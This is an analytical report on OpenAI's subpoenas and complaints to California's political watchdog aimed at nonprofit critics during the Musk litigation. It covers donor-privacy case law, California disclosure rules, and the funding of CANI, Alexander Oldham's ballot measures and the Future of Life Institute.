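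If that reasoning is right, OpenAI should have asked Musk about his donations before it asked Encode. It may have done so, since he was already producing documents in the case. Hughes also accepted that a party can sometimes use an outsider's files to check whether its opponent has handed over everything. OpenAI could reasonably have wanted to do this, because if Musk had secretly paid a critic, he might not have volunteered the records. Hughes's ruling, from a Delaware trial court, would not bind a California judge.

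### The orders of August 2025

OpenAI was already arguing with Musk and Meta about how much information it could demand when the first nonprofits received their subpoenas. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence for the trial judge, had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempts to acquire it and his past plans for the company.

Meta called the request for its documents "overly burdensome". It told the court that it had not joined the bid and that OpenAI should go to those who had, as Fortune (2025) reported. Musk's lawyers said that he and xAI had already given OpenAI their documents about the bid, and argued that OpenAI's other requests were irrelevant to the current phase of the case, according to NDTV's *Musk's Lawyers Ask US Judge To Block OpenAI*. In April Judge Gonzalez Rogers had put the dispute over the restructuring on a fast track to trial and postponed the antitrust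 claims indefinitely, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Discovery about the bid risked delaying a trial that was mainly about the restructuring.

OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted. Its lawyers said they needed more because many of the conversations about the bid had allegedly been oral, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents* (2025). That is a decent reason to ask both sides of a conversation for their notes, though it also suggests there was little on paper to find.

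Field reported that the magistrate judge was then reconsidering the earlier permission after seeing how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". The temporary block on discovery about the bid and Meta's part in it followed on 29 August.

It is unclear whether the magistrate judge meant the ruling to apply to the nonprofits. Koenig describes a ruling about the bid and Meta, and Field does not report that it suspended any nonprofit's subpoena. Its subject overlaps only with OpenAI's request to Encode about the bid and with the references to Meta and Zuckerberg in two other requests. A list of donors and a file on SB 53 fall outside that subject. The later subpoena to the Future of Life Institute also suggests that OpenAI's lawyers did not read the ruling as a ban on questioning nonprofits.

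Some of OpenAI's critics claimed more about the judge's reaction than the known facts support. Thezvi wrote that the judge had "admonished" the company for going far beyond questions about whether Encode was working with a competitor. The remark Field quotes was about Musk's attempts to acquire OpenAI. It suggests the judge thought OpenAI was asking for too much in general, but it was not a ruling on what Encode had to produce.

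### Private association, from the NAACP to First Choice

A nonprofit can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to join or support a group. The main precedent is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to drive the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, out of the state, and a state court ordered it to hand over its members' names and addresses. The NAACP refused, and the court fined it $100,000. Members whose names had come out had lost jobs and received threats. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, reasoning that forcing a group to reveal its members can restrain association as effectively as more direct measures. It also held that this protection applied even though Alabama had acted only through its courts, because a court order is an exercise of state power.

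*Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) applied this protection to a demand by private litigants. Two same-sex couples were challenging Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California, and they wanted the internal messages of the campaign behind it. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, used a test with two steps:

1. The group has to show that disclosure would plausibly discourage people from taking part, for example by exposing them to harassment or driving members away. It needs some objective evidence, but sworn statements from people involved can be enough.
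2. If the group succeeds, the side that wants the information has to show that it is highly relevant, which is a stricter standard than Rule 26 sets. It also has to show that the request is carefully tailored and that the information is not available elsewhere.

The campaign won, but the court protected only private messages among the people who shaped its strategy and messaging. The ruling therefore does not cover everything an advocacy group writes to outsiders.

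In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. A state that wants such names must show that the disclosure is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest, and must tailor its demand narrowly to that interest. California wanted the names to police fraud by charities. The Court agreed that this was important but found that it did not justify collecting the names from every charity in advance.

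The newest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). First Choice runs anti-abortion pregnancy centres in New Jersey, and the state's attorney general subpoenaed its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. According to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court* (2026), he wanted to ask a sample of them whether they had mistakenly believed the centres provided abortions. First Choice asked a federal court to stop him, but the lower courts thought it had sued too soon.

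On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could sue without waiting for a state court to enforce New Jersey's subpoena, because the subpoena had already injured the group by burdening its right of association (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections, Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Court that a demand for donors' names can discourage donors even if only government officials will see them (Mother Jones, *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers*, 2026). The Court did not decide whether New Jersey was entitled to the names, and sent the case back to the appeals court.

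The ruling is of limited use to a group like Encode, because First Choice was fighting to get into federal court and Encode could already have taken OpenAI's subpoena to a federal judge. The reasoning about donors is more useful. Kwon had defended the subpoenas as carrying no penalty, but the justices recognised that a demand can do harm before anyone enforces it. A nonprofit could cite that reasoning at the first step of the *Perry* test. OpenAI could answer that the Court was writing about the government. The justices referred to "an official demand" in a passage quoted in *9-0 US Supreme Court*, a press release from Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented First Choice. A subpoena signed by a company's lawyer carries a court's name but comes from a private party.

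### Demands by a state and demands by a company

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. If a state official demands documents to punish a group for its speech, that motive alone can make the demand unconstitutional. After Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press and social media, reported on extremist content on X, Texas and Missouri opened investigations and demanded documents from it. By late 2024, federal courts had provisionally blocked both demands as likely retaliation, as the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, recounted in a later case.

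A company does not violate the First Amendment by sending a subpoena to punish a critic. Its lawyers may be breaking the procedural rules against using discovery to harass, but the recipient would have to prove that, and lawyers rarely put such a motive in writing. This is one reason the argument over whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone matters less in court than it did on X. Another is that a judge can narrow an excessive request without deciding why a lawyer made it.

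The Constitution may still apply when a company asks a judge to compel an answer, because the judge is part of the government. The Ninth Circuit took that approach in *Perry*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amicus Brief*, filed in a lawsuit between X and Media Matters, argues that several federal appeals courts recognise a similar protection in private lawsuits. But the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, has been more hesitant.

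### X Corp. and the donors of Media Matters

Musk's company X sued Media Matters in November 2023, accusing it of driving away advertisers by manipulating images to make X look dominated by neo-Nazis. X then demanded documents showing who every donor was, where they lived, and when and how much they gave. It also demanded the group's communications with donors and potential donors. Grimmelmann, the Cornell law professor, had cases like this in mind when he compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's litigation against nonprofits that criticise X.

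The trial judge first told Media Matters to find the relevant documents and list the ones it considered protected. Media Matters did not search for documents covered by two of the four requests. In September 2024 the judge ruled that the group had given up any First Amendment protection and ordered it to hand over everything.

Media Matters appealed, and in *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024), three Fifth Circuit judges suspended the order until the court could hear the appeal. They called the group's behaviour "puzzling". They also pointed out that the strict test in *Bonta* applies to state action, whereas X was a private party seeking information from another. They acknowledged, though, that *Perry* had gone the other way. They left the constitutional question open and based their decision on Rule 26.

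X had argued that the donor list would show how Media Matters paid for its alleged wrongdoing, whether it was profiting from it, and how much it had operated in Texas. The trial judge thought the list could help prove malice. The Fifth Circuit doubted that X needed to know "every donor, big or small" for any of this, and saw no use for home addresses. Disclosure also carried a serious risk of harassment. Musk had said publicly that X would pursue "anyone funding that organization", and the trial judge had declined to issue a confidentiality order that both sides had agreed on.

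The appeal judges were more sympathetic to X's requests for communications about Musk or the platform. They thought some could be relevant, as long as X did not learn every donor's identity. A different panel could revise these views after a full hearing. At that hearing, in February 2025, the judges again questioned how donors' names would show that the article was false, Brewer (2025) reported in *5th Circ. Questions X's Need For Watchdog's Donor Lists*. Media Matters' lawyer told them that a court order to disclose donors was itself state action, according to Courthouse News.

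The decision does not bind courts in California, but Rule 26 is the same everywhere. Encode would have had a stronger claim to protection than Media Matters in one respect, because X was suing Media Matters over its own conduct, while nobody had accused Encode of a legal wrong. But OpenAI had a better reason than X to care about donors' identities. X wanted the names as indirect evidence of motive, while OpenAI suspected that one particular person was a donor, which the list could have confirmed.

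### Three of OpenAI's requests before an imaginary judge

Suppose that, after Encode refused, OpenAI had asked a federal judge in California in the autumn of 2025 to enforce three of its nine requests. The judge would have asked how each request related to OpenAI's counterclaims, and then whether it was worth the burden and whether OpenAI could get the information from someone else. If Encode had shown that disclosure would discourage its supporters, OpenAI would also have had to meet the stricter standard in *Perry*.

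Of OpenAI's requests, the one for documents about money from Musk would have had the best chance in court. OpenAI had accused him in its counterclaims of using "every tool available" to harm the company, and secret payments to its critics would fit that description. Evidence of such payments could also help OpenAI argue that he would do more harm unless the court stopped him. Even with a staff of three, Encode could search its records for his name and those of his companies without much work, and if it had taken nothing from him, no donor would lose any privacy.

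Encode's lawyers could have replied that both counterclaims rested on the takeover bid, and that a donation to a youth-led charity has little to do with whether that bid was a sham. They could also have said that OpenAI should ask Musk, whose foundation must list its grants in public tax filings. But those filings would not reveal a gift made through an intermediary, and OpenAI was entitled to doubt Musk's word. The judge would probably have granted this request in some form, but might have struck the part about "contemplated" or "potential" gifts, since it could cover a fundraiser's notes about rich people to approach.

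The demand for a list of every donor, with amounts and dates, is harder to defend. Apart from the chance that Musk had paid through an intermediary, OpenAI's best argument is that the request was less demanding than it sounds. OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" the funding, and a single spreadsheet might have been enough. A judge could also have let only OpenAI's outside lawyers, and nobody at the company, see the names.

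Like OpenAI, X asked for documents "sufficient to show" its critic's donors, and the Fifth Circuit still found the demand disproportionate. OpenAI did not ask for home addresses, but it had no evidence that Encode had any hidden donor, let alone that Musk was one. Donors who work in AI or do business with OpenAI might well stop giving if its lawyers could learn their names, though Encode would have needed sworn statements from some of them to prove this risk. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it needed every name. It could have first asked for a sworn denial that Encode had received money from Musk or anyone acting for him, or for a list of only the largest gifts. The judge would probably have refused the request as written and might have allowed one of those substitutes.

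The third request was for everything about SB 53. OpenAI had some reason to wonder whether Musk was involved, because he had publicly supported SB 1047, the bill's vetoed predecessor. If he were secretly funding a campaign to burden OpenAI with new rules, that could be part of the harassment OpenAI alleged. But SB 53 would have been an odd way to target OpenAI, since it applied to large AI developers in general, including the one Musk owned.

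The request's breadth is a bigger problem, because it named Musk only as an example. Encode would have had to search months of legislative work, most of which could not help prove anything about Musk. Its internal strategy discussions are close to what the Ninth Circuit protected in *Perry*, but its emails to legislators and former OpenAI employees are not, so for those it would have relied mainly on Rules 26 and 45. OpenAI's commercial interest in the bill is another good reason for a judge to be careful, even if its lawyers never meant to use the documents for lobbying.

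Thezvi, who is not a lawyer, reviewed all nine requests with help from OpenAI's GPT-5 and thought this one was the worst. A judge would most likely have narrowed it to documents about Musk's involvement.

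## Two California campaigns reported to the state's political watchdog

OpenAI could send subpoenas only because it was in a lawsuit with Musk, but it could raise questions about its critics' money without the lawsuit by complaining to California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC). The FPPC enforces state rules that require people who lobby or run ballot campaigns to report some of their finances. OpenAI complained to the FPPC about the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) in July 2025. In February 2026 it complained about Alexander Oldham, who had proposed two ballot measures on AI.

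A complaint to the FPPC is milder than a subpoena in one respect, because any records go to a public agency rather than to OpenAI's lawyers. But it accuses someone of breaking the law, and newspapers reported both complaints before the FPPC had ruled on either.

### What campaigners must disclose, and when

These rules come from the Political Reform Act, which California voters approved in 1974. The act treats lobbying the legislature differently from campaigning for a ballot measure, and CANI did both.

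| Activity | When the duty begins | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a lobbying firm, or employing someone who spends a third of a month's paid time talking to officials | At once, whatever the cost | The bills involved and the money spent |
| Sharing a lobbyist's cost among ten or more people or groups | At once | The same, plus what each member paid in |
| Influencing a bill without a lobbyist of one's own | At $5,000 in a quarter | The spender's own report |
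| Raising money for a ballot measure | At $2,000 in a year, but not before petitions begin to circulate | Contributors' names, including some earlier ones |

Under the rules in the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), a nonprofit that hires a lobbying firm has to report every quarter what it paid and which bills it tried to influence. It does not have to report the donations it receives on that form. Members' payments become public only if the group is a "lobbying coalition", meaning ten or more people or organisations that formed mainly to influence legislation and share a lobbyist's cost. Having "coalition" in its name does not make a group one. A donor who gives an organisation $5,000 or more in a quarter to hire a lobbyist may have to file separately. Unpaid volunteers do not count as lobbyists, and a group that hires a firm only to draft or monitor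 a bill does not have to report as a lobbyist's employer.

Ballot campaigns have to disclose more, but they can do it later. According to the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Campaign Disclosure Manual 3* (2024), a proposal legally becomes a "measure" only when its supporters begin to circulate petitions. In one of the manual's examples, a group that raises $20,000 to fight a draft initiative does not have to name its donors until the other side starts collecting signatures. The group then has ten days to register as a committee.

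From that point the committee also has to name earlier donors who knew, or had reason to know, that their money would go towards the measure. It must give the true source of each contribution, so a rival developer could not lawfully hide behind an intermediary. A nonprofit that spends more than $50,000 on ballot measures within a year may have to name the donors whose money it used. Some costs from before the petition stage, including legal fees for drafting the measure, never have to be reported. Under these rules, a backer could therefore secretly pay lawyers to write a proposal, but could not secretly pay for the signature drive.

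### CANI and AB 501

CANI's founders incorporated it in January 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI published its restructuring plan. The group wanted organisations that had promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit to keep that promise, and it sponsored a state bill to hold OpenAI to it. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that brings the idea to a legislator. Here it was Assemblymember Diane Papan, a Democrat, to whom CANI brought the idea.

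The text of AB 501 that Papan filed on 24 March would have blocked OpenAI's restructuring plan, though it did not name the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill applied to "startup venture capital nonprofits" that had taken in at least $100 million over any five-year period. It would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total or converting into a business corporation, including a public benefit corporation.

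The proposal lasted ten days. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reports that on 3 April Papan replaced the whole text, without an announcement, with provisions about liens on aircraft. She said she needed more time to work on the proposal. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed a petition for the bill, repeated a rumour that Altman had telephoned her just before the change. He gave no source and asked journalists to find out what had happened. The original provisions were never restored. GovBuddy's *AB 501* (2026) shows that Governor Newsom signed a bill with that number in September 2026, but that bill raises the penalty for filing false liens and lawsuits and does not mention nonprofits.

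Marcus also listed other people who had signed the petition, including Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley; Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard; and Yann LeCun, then a researcher at Meta. So the bill did have a supporter who worked for a competitor. But LeCun's job was publicly known, he signed under his own name alongside people who had no such employer, and nobody has produced evidence that Meta asked him to sign.

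### From a letter to a complaint

By the end of April, AB 501 had been a bill about aircraft for almost four weeks, but OpenAI still had its lawyer Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Newsom, write to CANI. According to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025), O'Leary wrote that Musk was running a coordinated campaign against OpenAI and that several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" from it. She asked whether CANI was affiliated or coordinating with Musk or anyone else, who funded it, and whether she could meet its president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner.

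OpenAI's lawyers also used the word "echo" two weeks later, in a letter to California's attorney general about a different coalition. In both letters, the evidence was that a critic's arguments resembled Musk's. But O'Leary did ask CANI a direct question, which a group that had just tried to change state law could reasonably expect.

Becky Warren, CANI's spokesperson, told Politico that Musk did not fund the group. She called it a "grassroots" organisation and named two of its funders, Lessig and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer who had criticised the company's use of copyrighted data and died in November 2024. The police concluded that he had taken his own life, which his family disputes.

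Musk publicly questioned the police's conclusion, and the Balaji family asked him to investigate further. This is a weak personal tie between him and one of CANI's funders, but it does not show that he gave the family or the group any money. Parents who want a death reinvestigated have an obvious reason to ask a famous man who has already taken an interest. Politico found no definite sign of a link between CANI and Musk apart from OpenAI's suggestions.

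Warren said the funders "included" Lessig and the family, but she did not say how much either had given or who the others were. CANI was too new to have filed a tax return. It had a spokesperson, and its registered agent came from Nielsen Merksamer, a well-connected law firm. None of this is suspicious in a group trying to pass a law, but it doesn't fit the description "grassroots" well.

OpenAI complained to the FPPC about CANI in July, after trying to subpoena the group. O'Leary wrote that CANI had committed "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and asked for an immediate investigation, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). OpenAI also accused CANI of having hidden ties to Musk.

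Each of these accusations could be true without the other. CANI would have broken the law if it had hired a lobbyist and failed to register, even if every dollar came from Lessig. It could also have taken a large general donation from Musk, hired a lobbyist, filed every report on time and never named him, because ordinary lobbyist employers report only their spending. The rules would have required disclosure of Musk's funding only in narrower circumstances, for instance if CANI legally counted as a lobbying coalition and he was a paying member, or if he had given it money specifically to hire a lobbyist. So even a finding against CANI might not have answered OpenAI's main question.

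There is no public account of what the FPPC decided, or of whether it opened an investigation.

OpenAI elaborated on its suspicion before it received an answer. Gizmodo reported in September that the company had described Gardner, who teaches test preparation for law school applicants, as a "prop" used to "hide the true identity" of an opponent. But OpenAI no longer seemed sure who that opponent was. According to Futurism, the hidden funders it suspected now included Zuckerberg and two investors in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay.

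### An open letter asking Musk for money

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October. On 1 December Poornima Ramarao, Balaji's mother, filed a ballot measure that would have let the state undo it. CANI was behind the measure too. According to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, the first version would have let a new state board reverse the conversion of a charitable research organisation into a business if the conversion happened on or after 1 January 2024.

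Ramarao filed a revised text in January 2026. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026) summarises a version in which the board would decide what converted charities still owed the public. Those organisations would also need the board's approval before making their advanced AI systems materially more capable.

A rival of OpenAI would have had good reason to like the measure. It applied to converted charities and to businesses that had received a charity's assets, so a developer that started as an ordinary company, like Musk's xAI, would normally have been exempt. Anyone would expect that exemption in a measure about charities that become businesses, whoever wrote it.

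Ramarao's *California Charitable Assets Protection Act* (2026) included a provision that would have been inconvenient for Musk. It disqualified from the board anyone who worked for, or had a significant financial relationship with, a major competitor of a company the board regulated. That would have kept xAI's employees from regulating OpenAI. The provision is only modest evidence of independence, because a front could have added it for appearances.

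CANI, which had been accused of secretly taking Musk's money, then publicly asked him for funding in an open letter on its website. The letter was also addressed to Zuckerberg, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Vitalik Buterin (a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum), and "All Other Well Endowed Individuals In a Position to Act".

The campaign needed rich donors. It had to collect signatures from 546,651 registered voters, which would cost about $8.2 million at Ballotpedia's 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature.

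If Musk had already been secretly funding CANI, the group seems to have had little reason to advertise for his help, unless the letter was meant as cover. The letter also shows that CANI was willing to take money from OpenAI's chief adversary. Warren had said only that Musk was not funding the group, and she had not ruled out his doing so later.

An open appeal also has the advantage of disclosure under the FPPC's rules. Anyone who answers a public request to fund a petition drive has reason to know what the money is for, so the campaign would have had to name such donors once signature gathering began, even those who had paid in advance. Voters would then have known about any gift from Musk and could have taken it into account.

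The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 4 February 2026. In March, Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* still listed it as a measure that might reach the November ballot. Press accounts do not name anyone who answered the open letter.

The rest of CANI's funding is still unexplained. Its known donors are a professor and a bereaved family, and the amounts they gave are not public. It is also unclear who paid its spokesperson or Rutan & Tucker, the San Francisco lawyers whom Ramarao listed as contacts for a 52-page measure. The lawyers may have worked for free, and if somebody did pay them to draft the measure, the campaign would not have had to report the cost.

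The evidence places CANI at "shared position" on the scale of connections to Musk, and the Balaji family also has a slight personal tie to him. CANI has undisclosed donors, but that doesn't place it at "undisclosed funding", because that level requires one of the donors to be a rival.

### Alexander Oldham's two measures

Oldham filed two measures of his own on the day Ramarao filed hers. He lives in Point Richmond, on the east side of San Francisco Bay, and had worked for his family's small boat-charter business. He had once hoped to make films and had never run a political campaign.

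His California AI Worker Protection Act would have created a commission that could license, audit and fine AI companies and refuse them permission to expand their systems' capabilities. Each company would have needed a plan to share AI's benefits with displaced workers and the public, keep its systems under human monitoring with a way to shut them down, and distribute control of those systems.

The California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act targeted AI developers that were nonprofits or public benefit corporations. A seven-member commission in the state's justice department would have checked whether these developers were keeping their promises to serve the public. According to the official summary in Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, the developers would also have needed the commission's approval before substantially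 expanding what their AI systems could do. The California Secretary of State published an estimate that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by charges on the developers.

The state cleared the accountability measure for signature gathering on 4 February 2026. Oldham had 180 days to collect 546,651 signatures, the same number Ramarao needed. He later said he had never intended a serious campaign and only wanted people to see the idea. Experienced campaigners were puzzled by a newcomer with two elaborate proposals, which many advocates dismissed. OpenAI began looking into who he was.

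### A stepsister at Anthropic

SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported in its account of Oldham's interview with Politico that OpenAI had found two connections through its enquiries. Oldham's stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother was a friend of, and had once invested with, Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI.

OpenAI asked the FPPC to investigate Oldham's connections in the technology industry. It also said he might be working with CANI, because his measures and Ramarao's had arrived on the same day.

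Oldham denied all of it. He said that he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather died twenty years earlier, and that her job was "a pure coincidence" that had not occurred to him. He said he had met Ravine a few times, about ten years before, and had never heard of CANI. He also said he had written the measures without lawyers or consultants, using chatbots for help with the legal details. Anthropic also denied any part in the measures, said it opposed them, and objected to "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees".

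He withdrew both measures in the last week of February, within days of news of the complaint. He blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI" and called himself naive for thinking he could put an idea out for people to look at. SFist's account gives no example of a threat, but it does describe a large company investigating his family and reporting him to a state agency. That pressure could easily frighten someone with no organisation behind him, even if everything OpenAI did was lawful.

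The suspicion about Ramarao's measure had some basis, because a reasonable investigator would have noticed its resemblance to Oldham's accountability measure. Both would have created seven-member boards to police the public promises of AI developers with nonprofit roots, and given those boards a say over more capable systems. But Ramarao and Oldham might well have had the same idea independently, because OpenAI's promises had been in the news for a year by then.

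The shared filing date is weaker evidence than it looks. Wolffe reported in *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules* that the attorney general had until the first week of February to give the pending measures a title and summary, which they needed before anyone could collect signatures. The state recommended submitting signatures by mid-April, so anyone hoping to reach the November 2026 ballot was running out of time by the beginning of December. OpenAI filed its own measure, on children's use of chatbots, on 5 December, so four of that season's five AI proposals were filed in the same week.

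OpenAI also had a competing measure, which provided that if it and another AI safety measure both passed and OpenAI's won more votes, the other would be void. The company therefore had a practical reason to want fewer AI measures on the ballot, apart from any concern about who was paying for them.

The theory that Anthropic was behind Oldham lacks a clear motive, because his proposals would have given the company little advantage over OpenAI. His licensing commission would have covered AI companies in general, including Anthropic. His accountability measure was aimed at public benefit corporations, a category that includes Anthropic and now OpenAI's main business. The official summary limits that measure to organisations incorporated under California law, so it might have missed both companies, which are incorporated in Delaware. The lack of a clear advantage does not rule out Anthropic's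 involvement, since companies sometimes support rules that bind them too if they expect to cope better than their rivals.

Oldham's links to Anthropic and Ravine are personal, and no evidence has emerged of money or instructions from either. No press account reports that he had begun to circulate petitions. If he had not, his proposals were not yet "measures" under the FPPC's definition, and he had no campaign contributors to disclose. Even if Anthropic had secretly paid someone to draft them, the payment would probably not have been reportable. As with CANI, there is no public account of an FPPC decision.

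### Does secrecy justify suspicion?

O'Leary's argument that OpenAI's critics should reveal who funds them is stronger as a general principle than as a case against these two campaigns. People who propose a law affecting a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars are asking for public power, and a backer with shares in a competitor could profit from the result. California's disclosure rules exist for much the same reason. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission says the rules are meant to tell voters who pays for political messages so that they can evaluate what they are told. A group that answers questions about its donors with two names and no amounts should expect more questions.

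But secrecy shows only that a group has donors it does not want to name, possibly for innocent reasons. OpenAI needed specific evidence that Musk was one of CANI's donors. It had the similarity between CANI's arguments and Musk's, and the name of the company that owned Gardner's house, but that name turned out to come from a street.

The theory became harder to disprove as the list of suspects grew. In the spring, O'Leary named only Musk in the letter, and CANI denied taking his money. By September, the unnamed donor could have been any of several billionaires with a stake in a competitor. Denying a tie to one of them does not rule out the others, and a group can clear itself completely only by naming all its donors.

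In Oldham's case, OpenAI did not know of any concealed money and was reasoning from his family ties. Anthropic and its competitors employ thousands of people around San Francisco Bay, most of whom have relatives or former flatmates nearby. A company that investigates a local critic thoroughly therefore has a good chance of finding a connection to someone who works for a rival. The tie would mean more if his stepsister's job had involved state policy, or if the two had been in touch about AI. Nobody has shown either. She would also have been a poor go-between for a company trying to hide its role, since OpenAI found the connection within weeks.

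A tie like this is still a fair reason for OpenAI to ask Oldham whether anyone at Anthropic had paid for or helped write his measures, and it could have published his answer alongside what it knew. His answer would have been easier to check if he had gone ahead. Gathering half a million signatures costs millions of dollars, which he did not have, and any backer who supplied the money would have had to appear in public filings from the first day of petitioning. Once he withdrew, there was no further campaign funding to disclose.

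## The Future of Life Institute, a critic that had taken Musk's money

OpenAI never showed that a rival had paid CANI or Oldham, but it was already public that Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that tries to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, especially AI. Of the seven nonprofits that OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed, it is the only one with a documented financial tie to Musk.

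### Two gifts from Musk and a far larger one from Vitalik Buterin

Musk announced his first gift, of $10 million, in January 2015. CSER (2015), a research centre in Cambridge that Musk also advised, said it would fund a worldwide programme of research grants, mostly for technical work on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. The institute awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round, according to a 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. Musk and the other founders launched OpenAI eleven months after he announced the gift, so he did not give this money to hurt it.

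The second gift came in 2021, when the Musk Foundation gave the institute $4 million, about 2.5 percent of what the foundation gave away that year. Alexander (2022) reported the gift in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, using the foundation's tax filing. Intellispect's *Musk Foundation*, a summary of the filing, lists the gift's purpose as the institute's general mission, so the money could presumably have paid for advocacy as well as research.

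The institute has been less forthcoming about the second gift. On its current *Finances* page, it credits Musk with "seed funding" for its first grant programme, without giving an amount, and does not mention the $4 million. A reader would probably conclude that his support ended in 2015. The gift was public, since anyone could look up the foundation's filing, but the institute could have mentioned it on the page, especially after OpenAI subpoenaed the institute over its links to Musk.

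Musk also had the title of external adviser. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page still listed him as one in July 2024, with a note that advisers had "no formal role" in its decisions. The list included the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died in 2018, so being on it is poor evidence that someone was giving advice. By July 2026 the institute had removed the whole list from the page. It's not clear when, or whether, Musk formally stopped being an adviser.

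Musk's two known gifts to the institute were much smaller than one from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In 2021 Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million on paper, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. The institute sold the tokens for around $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX. If that figure is roughly right, Musk's gifts add up to less than 3 percent of Buterin's.

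Buterin's money still seems to pay for nearly everything. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show revenue of $45.4 million, of which $45.2 million came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with the institute's executive director on its board. The accounts do not show where Lightcone got the money. The institute says that it covers its spending mainly from an endowment and that part of Buterin's gift serves as one, so he is the most likely source. All other donors together gave less than $37,000 that year, so Musk could not have given the institute more than that directly.

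The accounts for 2023, the year of the pause letter, make Musk's influence slightly harder to rule out. InfluenceWatch reports that one unnamed individual gave $600,000, almost the institute's entire income that year. Even if the donor was Musk, the institute had hundreds of millions of dollars from someone else and could have turned him down.

Buterin provided nearly all of the institute's money, which gave him far more leverage than Musk had, so he is the better test of whether donors steer it. He has publicly distanced himself from the institute. By BingX's account, he had expected it to cash out no more than $10–25 million of his tokens, and he disliked its move from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political campaigning about AI. He also thought some of the safeguards it proposed were too fragile. The institute evidently chose its own direction after taking his money,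 which it could do because he had attached no conditions.

The institute now refuses donations from companies trying to build AGI, and names Musk's company (as SpaceXAI) and Anthropic among them. As worded, the rule covers companies but not their owners, so a personal donation from Musk would not clearly break it.

Musk's connection to the institute counts as disclosed funding, though the disclosure was patchy, and a personal tie. He made both known gifts before he owned a direct competitor to OpenAI. To call the institute his front, OpenAI would also need evidence that he directed it. The best candidate for that evidence is a letter from March 2023.

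### The letter asking for a six-month pause

The letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Musk, who had quietly incorporated xAI that month, was among the first signatories.

OpenAI later pointed to that timing in its counterclaims. Within days of publication, people were already saying that Musk wanted to slow down the competition, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described his foundation as the institute's primary donor. Reuters later corrected "primary" to "major".

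The terms of the pause give the theory its best support. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train the systems it covered. That pool plainly included OpenAI but not xAI. While the leaders paused, a new company could have hired researchers, bought chips and trained a model as strong as GPT-4 without violating the terms.

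Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, told Reuters that the accusation was "quite hilarious". He said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". According to the FAQs, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI nonprofits and AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk and the other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

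The institute also addressed catching up, though in answer to a question about other countries. It wrote that a six-month pause "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" This was probably true for xAI, whose first chatbot, Grok, came out in November 2023, after a pause beginning in March would have ended. But xAI could have benefited without catching up. If OpenAI had stopped for six months while xAI kept building, xAI would have been up to six months less far behind.

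The terms also have an innocent explanation. The institute was worried about systems stronger than any that existed, and a pause on those necessarily restricts whoever is closest to building them. Any honest proposal for such a pause would have helped the companies behind them, including several that Musk did not own.

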